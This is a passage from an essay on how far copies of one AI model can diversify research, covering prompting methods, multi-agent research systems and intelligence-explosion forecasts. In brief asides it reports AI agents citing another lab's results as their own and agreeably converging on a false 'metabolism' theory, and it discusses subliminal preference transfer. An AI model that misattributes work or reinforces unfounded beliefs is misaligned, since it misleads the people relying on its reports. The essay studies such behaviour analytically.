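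In a stronger method, the model named five broad directions in a single planning step, and the software then assigned 30 of the 150 answers to each. Combined with the instruction to stand out, this gave the best balance of diversity, quality and cost. Showing copies the earlier answers they should avoid also worked well, but it cost much more because the models had to write everything twice.

The finding that added variety didn't lower quality may not carry over to research, because an odd experiment may waste computing time, whereas an odd slogan is rarely wrong. The planning step also can't add a direction that the model doesn't name.

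Persona instructions tell a copy to think like a particular kind of researcher. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar approach in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, using profiles of 95 real AI researchers. They asked a model for a research idea to suit each person, then measured how similar each idea was to the one closest to it.

With brief profiles and one attempt each, the average similarity was 0.704. Detailed profiles, with software choosing the best-fitting of several ideas for each person, lowered it to 0.663. The full system also penalised repetition. At each step, it chose the researcher *r* and idea *d* with the highest value of

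*A*(*r*, *d*) − λρ(*d*),

where *A* is how well the idea fits the researcher, ρ is its similarity to the closest idea already chosen, and λ is the strength of the penalty. This lowered the similarity to 0.608 and kept 99.9% of the average fit score.

More than half of the improvement therefore came from the penalty rather than the detailed profiles. The profiles described 95 different people, so some of the variety came from outside the model. A company that asked its model to invent 95 personas might get much less variety.

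### Different reading

Copies can also start from different papers. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used ten open models to generate 45,000 research ideas on 15 machine learning topics. Models received either the topic alone or the topic with eight papers, which were chosen by one of five methods. For each topic and method, a model received ten sets of papers and produced five ideas from each.

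Ideas generated from the same set of papers were 5.6% to 17.9% less diverse than ideas generated with no papers. When Wang and colleagues pooled ideas from different sets, diversity was 10.2% to 18.1% higher for four of the five methods of finding papers. The fifth method brought no gain because it followed chains of citations, which led to similar papers each time. Giving every copy the same reading list could therefore make the copies less varied than giving them nothing to read.

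These percentages come from models released in 2025, and the advantage disappeared in the same families' 2026 models. Reading different papers raised the average distance between ideas by 0.015 in the older models but lowered it by 0.015 in the newer ones, mainly because the newer models produced more varied ideas without any papers. Reading different papers had little effect on the quality of the older models' ideas. It helped the newer models more, because their ideas without papers were worse than those of the older models.

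Wang and colleagues also removed each of the eight papers in turn to measure its influence on an idea. In 79.3% of ideas, one or two papers had the most influence on all four parts: the motivation, the core idea, the approach and the plan for testing it. The paper in first position on the list had an outsized influence even after they shuffled the order. Shuffling the list for each copy might therefore add a little variety without extra computation.

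### Analogies from distant fields

The largest measured gain from changing the instructions came from asking for analogies. In *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026) had a model list the objects in a research problem and the relations between them, then look for a problem with the same relations in another field. The model then searched that field for a solution.

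For example, an implant that releases a cancer drug into the body resembles an underground tank that leaks chemicals into soil. In both, a substance spreads from a fixed source through uneven material. The model generated the idea of using software that predicts how pollution moves through groundwater.

Shen and colleagues tried this on 50 problems with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, collecting 150 solutions per problem. They measured diversity with the Vendi score, which Bisht and colleagues also used to measure the diversity of hypotheses.

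| Request | Vendi score of the 150 solutions | Claude's solutions judged novel |
|---|---|---|
| Find a solution | 5.8 | 1.6% |
| Find a solution from another field | 8.3 | 21.6% |
| Find an analogy, then a solution | about 16 | 50.4% |

Simply asking the models for a solution from another field helped much less, because they kept choosing the same few fields. Analogies produced only about 1.3 times as many different solutions as the next best method. The rest of the gain in Vendi score came from the solutions being further apart in meaning.

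People compared the solutions from analogies with those from asking for another field, and judged the analogical ones more novel 78% of the time. They considered the analogical solutions reasonable 67% of the time, so about a third may have been unpromising. A laboratory that can test many ideas would probably accept that, but one that can run only a few experiments would first have to identify the unpromising ones. Shen and colleagues also implemented analogical solutions to four biomedical problems and got good results, including the best scores so far on two datasets for predicting the properties of short pieces of DNA or RNA. These tests show that some of the analogies were useful, but not what fraction would be.

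### Keeping groups apart

Copies that start with different ideas can converge when they talk to each other. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studied agents that played researchers at different career stages. The agents held four rounds of discussion, with tools for searching the literature, and wrote a proposal in the fifth. The study found that ideas narrow in such groups and attributes this to discussion making the agents' ideas depend on one another. Xu and colleagues likewise cite evidence that some patterns of interaction make AI agents agree too early.

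One remedy is to delay the discussion. *The Station* (Chung and Du, 2025) describes a simulated research community in which AI agents run experiments, publish papers and write to one another. New agents cannot access the others' papers and forums for their first 50 turns. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) describes a later version in which this period is 20 turns.

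Isolation requires no extra training, but separated groups may repeat one another's failures. Neither study compares the Station with a version that has no isolation period, so they can't show how much variety isolation preserves. The case for delaying communication depends mainly on simulations such as Zollman's and on the trials in which agents that could see one another's scores converged on an early leader.

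### Archives and training

Evolutionary search has a model modify existing solutions, keeps the ones that score best, and repeats. This can quickly eliminate whole families of methods. If the search keeps ten solutions and the ten best all use self-training, it drops a distillation method in eleventh place, even if a few more changes would have made that method the best. An evolutionary archive instead sorts solutions by kind and keeps the best of each, so the distillation method survives.

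AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs, uses a database partly inspired by such archives. When Georgiev, Tao and colleagues tested it on 67 mathematical problems in 2025, it rediscovered the best known solutions in most cases and improved on several. These results don't show how much the archive contributed compared with the model or the automatic scoring. An archive also uses computing time on solutions that are currently worse, and someone has to decide in advance what counts as a different kind of solution.

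Developers can instead train a model to give more varied answers. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several such methods. One, DivPO, favours answers that are both good and rare when choosing training examples. Another, CRPO, rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness.

The effect on quality depends on why raters preferred the common answer. Return to the example of ten equally likely ideas, where raters score the familiar one a point above the rest and the penalty β for changing the model is 0.25. Preference training raises the familiar idea's share to 86%. Now add a bonus of −*c* ln *q*(*y*) to the reward for each answer *y*, where *q*(*y*) is its probability after training, so that rarer answers earn more. With ten equally likely ideas, the ideal result becomes

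*q*(*y*) ∝ e^(*r*(*y*)/(β + *c*)).

If *c* is 0.75, the familiar idea's share falls to 23% and the average rating falls by 0.63 points. The lower rating means the company has lost quality if the familiar idea really was better, but not if the raters simply liked what they recognised.

Researchers can also adjust a trained model directly. *CreativityNeuro* changed selected weights and compared this with steering the model's internal activity as it writes. On two tests with longer answers, these methods reduced repetition within a model by only 2.4% to 6.6%.

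Fine-tuning could turn copies into specialists, as one of Forethought's interviewees predicted, but there seems to be little evidence on whether they would propose different research. A specialist in chip design should at least know things that a specialist in training data does not. But they may still judge alike, as did the two judges that Hossain and colleagues trained from one starting model. Different training material might make specialists differ more, but they may also become worse at tasks outside their speciality.

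The source of that material matters too. Du and Chung had agents study subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from unrelated text written by another model. For example, a model can come to like cats after training on lists of numbers written by a model that likes cats. If a company trains all its specialists on text by one model, they might pick up some of that model's preferences along with the specialist knowledge.

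### The Station and mixed models

The most expensive option is to use models from several companies. These models often produce similar ideas, but they may still differ enough to help one another. The Station is a prominent example. In Du and Chung's version, three Gemini agents, two Claude agents and one GPT agent choose their own research directions and build on one another's papers. Each agent can leave notes for a successor that runs on the same model.

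Wesley's mixed teams worked in the Station and found new results on five mathematical problems. They mostly tackled problems already used to test AlphaEvolve. Their results include new exact arrangements of 604 equal spheres that all touch a central one in 11 dimensions, and a better lower bound for a problem posed by Paul Erdős. They also proved theorems that explain how some of the constructions work.

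Du and Chung then gave the agents questions with no score to guide them. They took the main questions from three recent machine-learning papers, withheld the findings and cut off internet access. They divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts and counted how many the agents rediscovered with supporting evidence. The other systems in the table had about as much time for experiments, or more.

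| System | Models doing the research | Findings rediscovered |
|---|---|---|
| Station | Gemini, Claude and GPT | 62.7% |
| AI Scientist-v2 | Gemini | 20.6% |
| AI Scientist-v2 | Claude | 17.2% |
| Codex Multiagent-v2 | GPT | 15.4% |
| AI Scientist-v2 | GPT | 14.4% |

Some models may have seen some of the findings in training, but that applies to every row. The large gap doesn't show that mixing models helped, because the systems differ in many other ways. The Station requires agents to stick to a direction for at least 60 turns and regularly makes them review their work as an outside expert would. With the same mixture of models, removing both rules lowered the score on one of the three questions from 75.8% to 57.9%. Du and Chung acknowledge that they haven't isolated the effect of each difference.

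A controlled test would run the Station separately with four teams on the same budget: six Gemini agents, six Claude agents, six GPT agents and a mixture. The mixed team would have to beat the best single-model team. If the single-model teams rediscovered 50%, 60% and 70% of the findings, a mixed team that rediscovered 65% would beat their average but do worse than copies of the best model.

The nearest thing to such a test comes from competition mathematics. *STAR-PólyaMath* describes a system in which several agents, all copies of one model, work on a problem under a supervisor. The system consistently did worse when a mixture of models replaced the single one. Some of the replacements were weaker, which could explain the result, and contests reward correct answers rather than a wide range of approaches. Some studies of debates between AI models have found that mixing models helps.

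Mixing different models doesn't guarantee disagreement either. Chung and Du also put five models from four companies in a version of the Station with no task. The agents noticed that identical actions used up different amounts of their text allowance. This happened because messages from other agents varied in length, but the agents decided that the Station was alive and had a metabolism. They then took turns being active out of respect for the metabolism, which shortened the messages and seemed to confirm their theory. Chung and Du blame the models' agreeableness and the lack of outside evidence that could have disproved the theory.

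### Competing for computing time

Another proposal is to organise agents as competing research groups. Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, describe a community of AI laboratories that share a limited computing budget. A human "mayor" announces a call for proposals and a sum of money. Each laboratory chooses what to study, and its lead agents decide whether to apply. Three AI judges score the applications, and the best receive grants. Each winner then directs about a hundred agents.

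Asaria and colleagues add variety by giving lead agents different attitudes. Some propose risky work, some extend earlier results, and sceptics apply for money to check other groups' findings. Laboratories present their results at occasional conferences, so they have time to develop different approaches before they learn which is ahead.

They have run this system with about 10,000 agents. The first call for proposals was limited to better ways to train language models. Over several calls, laboratories submitted about 150 proposals, and a few dozen received grants. One laboratory reported that growing a large model from a smaller trained one reached the same quality with about 30% less computing, but not all of the other laboratories that tested the claim agreed.

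That disagreement is a good sign, since the laboratories had not exchanged messages. But the community's work converged on growing models, even though the first call named no technique. The laboratories also weren't completely separate. One agent found another laboratory's experiment in a list of running jobs, mistook it for its own earlier work and cited the results.

Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their community with a central planner or with unorganised agents using the same amount of computing. They cite one small earlier experiment in which 16 agents with review panels and reputations produced more novel and better findings than independent agents with the same budget.

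Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) tested a related design with matched budgets in *AutoScientists*. Their agents form teams around promising hypotheses, criticise proposals before using computing time, and share their failures. On a language-model training task, the teams reached a target 1.9 times as fast as a single-agent system. Starting from an already strong solution, they found seven further improvements, while the single agent found none. This is good evidence for organised teams, but it doesn't show whether variety, criticism or shared records caused the improvement.

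### The same judge

Most of these methods change what copies propose, but an AI model often still decides which proposals are good. In the Station, GPT-5.5 carries out every agent's periodic review, even for agents that normally run on other models. Du and Chung chose this because they found GPT agents more rigorous, but it lets one model's taste influence the direction of all the others. GPT-5.5 also wrote the final reports and graded them. The grading seems reliable, since it agreed with an expert on 64 of 66 judgements, but checking whether a report contains a known finding is much easier than recognising a promising new question.

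Du and Chung asked an author of one of the three papers to rate 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond the paper's findings. The expert gave 75% of them a score of 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because they concerned minor details. One expert can be wrong, but the agents chose these directions despite regular reminders to consider what a human researcher would find important.

A shared judge can undo much of the added variety. Suppose a laboratory funds the top 5% of proposals, scores follow a bell curve, and the judge marks unusual proposals down by one standard deviation. An unusual proposal's chance of funding falls from 5% to about 0.4%. The copies would have to produce about 12 times as many unusual proposals to get the same number funded.

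Changing the judge's instructions may not add enough variety. Asaria and colleagues gave each judge a different question: whether the method was sound, whether the work was worth its cost, and whether it was a bet worth taking. The third judge, which assessed boldness, scored proposals about 12 points lower, out of 100, than the other two. Either bold proposals were scarce or the judge was too harsh, and Asaria and colleagues suggest rescoring the proposals with different instructions to find out. But if the same model scores them both times, it could make the same mistake. Using judges from several companies would help only a little, because their models share many mistakes too.

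Asaria and colleagues also suggest a lottery among proposals close to the funding line, which would help those that the judge scored slightly too low. To find larger errors, a laboratory would have to fund a random sample of low-scoring proposals and compare their results with those of the top-scoring ones. If the two groups succeeded equally often, the judge's scores would not be helping to pick better proposals. But when each experiment is a large training run, even a small sample could cost more than the laboratory is willing to spend.

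## How should forecasts of rapid AI research count copies?

Many forecasts of fast AI progress turn a number of researchers into a speed of research with one equation:

speed of progress ∝ *N*^λ

*N* is the number of researchers and λ is the parallelization exponent. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the speed. Forecasters usually choose a lower value, because people repeat one another's work, wait for one another's results and spend time coordinating. Economists call this "stepping on toes". (Gamma, which Kirk-Giannini and his critic argued about, instead governs how many researchers a given amount of computing provides.)

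A thousandfold increase in researchers makes progress about 126 times faster if λ = 0.7, but only 16 times faster if λ = 0.4. If copies are so alike that a thousand of them count as only a hundred researchers, the speed-up at λ = 0.7 falls to 25.

A constant discount like this is only one way similarity could enter the equation. Each extra copy might instead add less than an extra person would, which would lower λ itself. Or extra copies might add nothing beyond a certain number. The table shows the speed-up in each case, with λ = 0.7 except where marked.

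| Increase in researchers | Counted in full | Worth a tenth | λ = 0.4 | Never worth more than a 1,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 25 | 5 | 6 | 25 |
| 10,000-fold | 631 | 126 | 40 | 126 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 15,849 | 3,162 | 251 | 126 |

With a hundred times as many copies, a constant discount gives much the same result as a lower λ, and the ceiling has no visible effect. With a million times as many, the constant discount gives 25 times the speed that the ceiling does. Forecasters who divide the number of copies by ten are therefore choosing the mildest of the three adjustments. Some evidence supports something closer to a ceiling. When Zhong and colleagues made their populations of agents up to 17 times larger, the agents' proposals matched human papers only slightly better.

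### Where λ comes from

Davidson and Houlden (2025) use λ = 0.6 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* and say they know of no good evidence for the value of λ. A λ of 0.4 is near the low end of what forecasters use and seems to come from studies of software teams.

History is a poor guide to λ because two things usually change at once. As a field hires more people, it also uses up its easier ideas. A common way to write this is

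growth rate of the technology ∝ *N*^λ / *S*^β,

where *S* is the level the technology has reached and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Suppose that a field's workforce doubles every decade while its technology improves at a steady rate. The new people may be adding a lot while ideas get much harder to find, or adding little while ideas get only slightly harder. Values of 0.6 for λ and 0.5 for β fit this history exactly as well as 0.3 and 0.25. The record reveals the ratio of λ to β, but neither number separately.

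A sudden jump in the number of researchers would make it possible to separate λ, which describes how research output scales with the number of researchers working at once, from the effect of ideas getting harder to find, because ideas would have no time to get harder. Such jumps are rare in human science because training a scientist takes years. Running many copies of an AI researcher would cause one, so forecasters need λ for the kind of change that has the least historical evidence.

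### When does progress feed on itself?

Forecasters of an intelligence explosion care most about a different number, *r*. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defines it as the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, progress keeps speeding up even with a fixed stock of hardware when *r* is above 1, and slows down when *r* is below 1.

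The report explains this with an example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two months and two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress is accelerating. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress is slowing down.

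This example assumes that the two researchers never write the same paper. If they overlap, so that each doubling of their number produces only 1.4 times as many different papers, the second doubling in the accelerating case takes 2.1 months and the third takes 2.3, so growth slows instead of accelerating. Forethought notes that its growth curves leave out this duplication of work, known as "stepping on toes".

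Estimates of *r* come from human research. For computer vision, Epoch AI compared gains in efficiency with the number of researchers in the field and got a central estimate of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for software that solves logic puzzles.

Davidson and Houlden start from the 1.4 and raise it to about 4, because better training methods also make models more capable and developers keep improving models after the main training. They then lower it to 1.2, because in their scenario computing power stops growing and software gets closer to its limits. None of these adjustments concerns how alike the AI researchers are.

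Their model also includes the computing power available for experiments, *C*, and the speed at which each researcher thinks, *v*:

growth rate of software ∝ (*N*^λ × *v*)^α × *C*^(1−α) / *S*^β.

Here α is the importance of thinking relative to experiments, which they set at 0.5. Their middle values for λ and β are 0.6 and 0.25. In their scenario, 30 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replace each employee. The extra copies make progress 30^0.3, or 2.8, times faster, and the extra speed makes it 30^0.5, or 5.5, times faster, for a combined factor of about 15. They compare this with surveys of AI researchers and other estimates, and settle on a cautious middle value of 8.

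If the 30 copies were worth only three people, their contribution would fall from 2.8 to 1.4, and the total from 15 to about 8. Dividing the number of copies by ten to account for their similarity therefore halves the initial speed-up. It doesn't change *r*, so progress starts more slowly but still accelerates.

A lower λ has a larger effect. In this model *r* = λα/β, so *r* drops to 1 when λ is 0.5. If people have a λ of 0.6 and copies have a λ of 0.4, *r* falls from 1.2 to 0.8, and the explosion doesn't happen. The change would be hard to notice at first because, before software nears its limits, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last if λ is 0.6 and about 4% more if λ is 0.4.

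Davidson and Houlden miss this effect in their simulations because they draw values of *r* and of the product λα separately, so a low λ doesn't come with a low *r*. They reason that the evidence bears on *r* directly, so if λ turns out to be low, ideas must be getting harder to find more slowly than they thought. That is sensible for human researchers, because the evidence comes from human research. But if copies overlap more than people do, that doesn't make ideas easier to find. A forecaster who thinks copies have a lower λ than people should lower *r* in proportion.

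### Taste, and the ability to use a crowd

The AI Futures Model, which forecasters behind *AI 2027* released at the end of 2025, depends less on the number of researchers than on research taste, which it treats as the value a researcher gets from each experiment. In the model, once AI has automated coding, the supply of computing power for experiments limits progress, so choosing better experiments matters more than adding researchers. With one of the forecasters' middle settings, improvements in taste alone are not enough for an explosion, because each doubling of the speed-up takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, however, the doublings get faster.

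This model defines one milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, in terms of a hypothetical company where every human researcher has the taste of the company's best one. That resembles the company staffed entirely by Avas. But the model measures how good the researchers' taste is and has no term for how much their choices overlap, so a thousand researchers who would all choose the same excellent experiment count the same as a thousand who would choose different excellent ones.

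Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects to a different feature of the standard equation, which is that for any λ above zero, enough researchers can make progress as fast as you like. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, then build them, then test them.

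He proposes that the useful amount of research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide up their work and put the results together. Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents is one example. What happens after automation depends on how fast this technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the number of researchers, the standard forecast holds.
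- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell comes closest to making the objection about copies. He says the biases of today's AI instances are highly correlated, and that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he lists diversity among the ways automation could affect research besides adding researchers, so the model he describes has no separate quantity for it. He also expects AI teams to eventually become more diverse than human teams, because neural networks are much easier to alter than brains.

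None of these models represents similarity among copies separately, but it could naturally be included in the ceiling in Trammell's model. He says that a million AI researchers are useful only if they can come up with plans that don't repeat one another. If the ceiling included similarity, methods for adding variety, such as giving each copy a different starting direction, would count as parallelization technology.

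### Does a human λ fit copies?

Any λ estimated from human research already reflects human duplication. Scientists race to solve the same protein structures and crowd into the same topics, which helps explain why λ is below 1. Subtracting everything that copies repeat would therefore count some of the loss twice. Forecasters need to adjust only for the difference in duplication between copies and people.

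In the earlier example of 100 possible approaches, matching 100 people took about 900, 500 or 200 copies, depending on how much the people crowded into the same approaches. If those ratios held for larger groups, a thousand copies would match 111, 200 or 500 people. With λ = 0.7, research would speed up by a factor of 27, 41 or 77.

Copies could also have advantages over people that a human λ doesn't capture. They can share code and complete records of their experiments, and a new copy needs no years of training. They don't compete for credit, so none has a reason to hide a promising result or rush out a rival version. Trammell thinks the switch from people to AI could bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together. But sharing also has a drawback, because agents that see one another's scores tend to converge on whichever approach leads early.

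A company can also copy its best researcher. AI researchers surveyed for *AI 2027* guessed that a laboratory would progress about 2.5 times as fast if all its staff were as good as its best people. With λ = 0.7, a laboratory would need 3.7 times as many researchers to get the same gain from numbers alone, and more if experiments were scarce. Higher average ability could therefore cancel a fairly large discount for similarity. But the survey question was about ability, and excellent researchers may be worth more if they think differently from one another.

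λ for copies could therefore be higher or lower than the human value. A forecast that uses the human value for copies assumes that these effects cancel out.

### Smarter researchers instead of more of them

In a reply to a reader, Davidson agreed that most of the progress in an intelligence explosion would probably come from AI researchers becoming smarter, and less from having more copies or faster ones. A company that already has a huge number of copies would gain little from doubling that number.

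Davidson's model expresses greater intelligence as an equivalent number of extra copies. In his illustration, researchers who are one standard deviation more able are worth three times as many researchers, which makes progress 1.5 times faster. He assumes that every further standard deviation has the same effect, so a genius who makes progress ten times faster counts as about 500 ordinary researchers. Davidson accepts that perhaps no number of ordinary researchers could achieve what the genius does. He assumes both that intelligence can be converted into copies and that more copies always help. These assumptions are unrealistic, but he hopes they roughly cancel out.

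Forecasters should apply a discount for lack of diversity only to the part of the increase that consists of literal copies. If most of the "copies" in the model stand for greater intelligence, dividing the whole number by ten would wrongly discount the gain from smarter researchers too.

But the conversion is very uncertain. Davidson's settings imply that a tenfold increase in effective training compute makes researchers about four times as productive, while his calculation from survey answers gave a factor of only 2.2. He suggested he might have given too much weight to intelligence.

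A small experiment gives a rough idea of how much a better model helps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. People with Fable 5 matched the eight-hour result of those with Opus 4.6 after about 4.4 hours, or 1.8 times as fast (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). Achieving the same speedup only by adding researchers would take 2.7 times as many if λ is 0.6, or 4.3 times as many if it is 0.4. This was a pilot on one task with a clear measure of success, so it provides little evidence about research in which people have to choose the question.

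Making a model smarter doesn't by itself make its copies more diverse, and more capable models don't seem to make more independent mistakes. But a smarter model may find approaches its predecessor would never have tried, as happened with the hardest mathematics problems, and then it no longer matters that the older model missed them.

### The limit set by experiments

Limited computing power for experiments reduces the value of extra researchers, however varied they are. The table gives the speed-up from a thousandfold increase in researchers, with and without a fixed amount of computing power. The last two rows use Davidson and Houlden's assumption that thinking and experiments are equally important.

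| | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments no obstacle | 126 | 16 |
| Same, copies worth a tenth | 25 | 6.3 |
| Fixed computing power | 11 | 4.0 |
| Same, copies worth a tenth | 5.0 | 2.5 |

The discount divides the speed-up by five when experiments are no obstacle and λ is 0.7, but by just over two when computing power is fixed. Miscounting the copies therefore matters less in the second case, which AI companies are likely to face.

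But the equation treats all computing power as equally well spent, whereas copies with the same taste may all favour the same poor experiments. If shared taste wasted half of the experiments, *C* would effectively be halved and progress would be about 29% slower, and adding more copies with the same taste would not fix this.

Researchers disagree about how tight the limit is. Those interviewed for *AI 2027* thought having only a tenth of their computing power would slow their progress by 40%, which suggests they could adapt to a shortage fairly well. Forethought points out that more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that copies could design experiments more carefully and stop unpromising ones early. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But some techniques work only in large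 models, so a company that relied on small experiments would never discover them.

The formula also assumes that more thinking can always make up for fewer experiments. If some questions can be settled only by a large training run, extra copies will eventually add nothing, even if they all think differently.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI helping with the research.

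Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 employees, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80% estimate.

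Cotra (2026), who is employed by METR but did not work on the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress requires a much larger increase in research labour. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better software, so software research would have to become perhaps two to three times faster. If experiments matter as much as labour, labour would have to grow by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, which brings her rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

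Cotra stresses that a tenfold gain in labour is like giving every researcher ten days for each day, and that hiring nine more people per researcher would achieve much less. Matching that gain would take about 46 times as many people if λ = 0.6 and about 316 times as many if λ = 0.4, which is more than Anthropic could have hired.

In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, similarly distinguishes labour from progress. Its best guess is that if researchers worked four times as fast, AI progress would be only 1.75 times as fast.

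AI's share of the acceleration may be smaller than METR thinks. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when a company's researchers become more productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. In the model he uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Doubling progress takes 3.5 times as much labour if computing power stays the same, but only twice as much if computing power also doubles. He estimates that counting the extra computing power lowers AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

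Even a smaller share would be evidence that copies of a few similar models can speed up research substantially. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. This would be surprising if sameness were already a severe obstacle.

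But Anthropic's copies work alongside a varied human staff, as in Kirk-Giannini's version of the Ava example. A doubling of speed there can't show what would happen at a company that had replaced all its staff with copies. METR's estimate also doesn't compare Anthropic's copies with an equally able but more varied AI workforce.

The acceleration has also appeared mainly where similarity should do the least harm. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found it on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers. A fourth measure, which allowed models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though there was less early data for it. Such benchmarks measure how quickly models improve at known tasks, not how many research approaches a company tried or which ones it overlooked.

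### Measuring λ for copies

Companies could measure λ for copies instead of using an estimate from human research. Trammell suggests giving groups of AI agents of increasing size the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. Because every group starts from the same point, the comparison separates the effect of adding researchers from the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

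Suppose 100 agents make progress four times as fast as ten agents. Then λ is about 0.6, since 10^0.6 is about 4. If 1,000 agents are only twice as fast as 100, λ has fallen to 0.3 and the group may be approaching a ceiling. Each agent would need the same computing budget in every group, or the experiment would also measure the effect of a shortage of computing power.

To find out how much of the loss comes from similarity, researchers could repeat the test with the same number of agents but different starting directions, and again with several models of equal ability. If the varied groups were much faster, forecasters could use the difference to estimate how much similarity slows research. If they were no faster, the loss would more likely come from work that has to happen in sequence or from poor coordination. The test would have to include large groups, because a trial with 100 copies would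 not reveal a ceiling at 1,000. It would also have to include some problems without an automatic score, since copies are most likely to share an undetected mistake on those.
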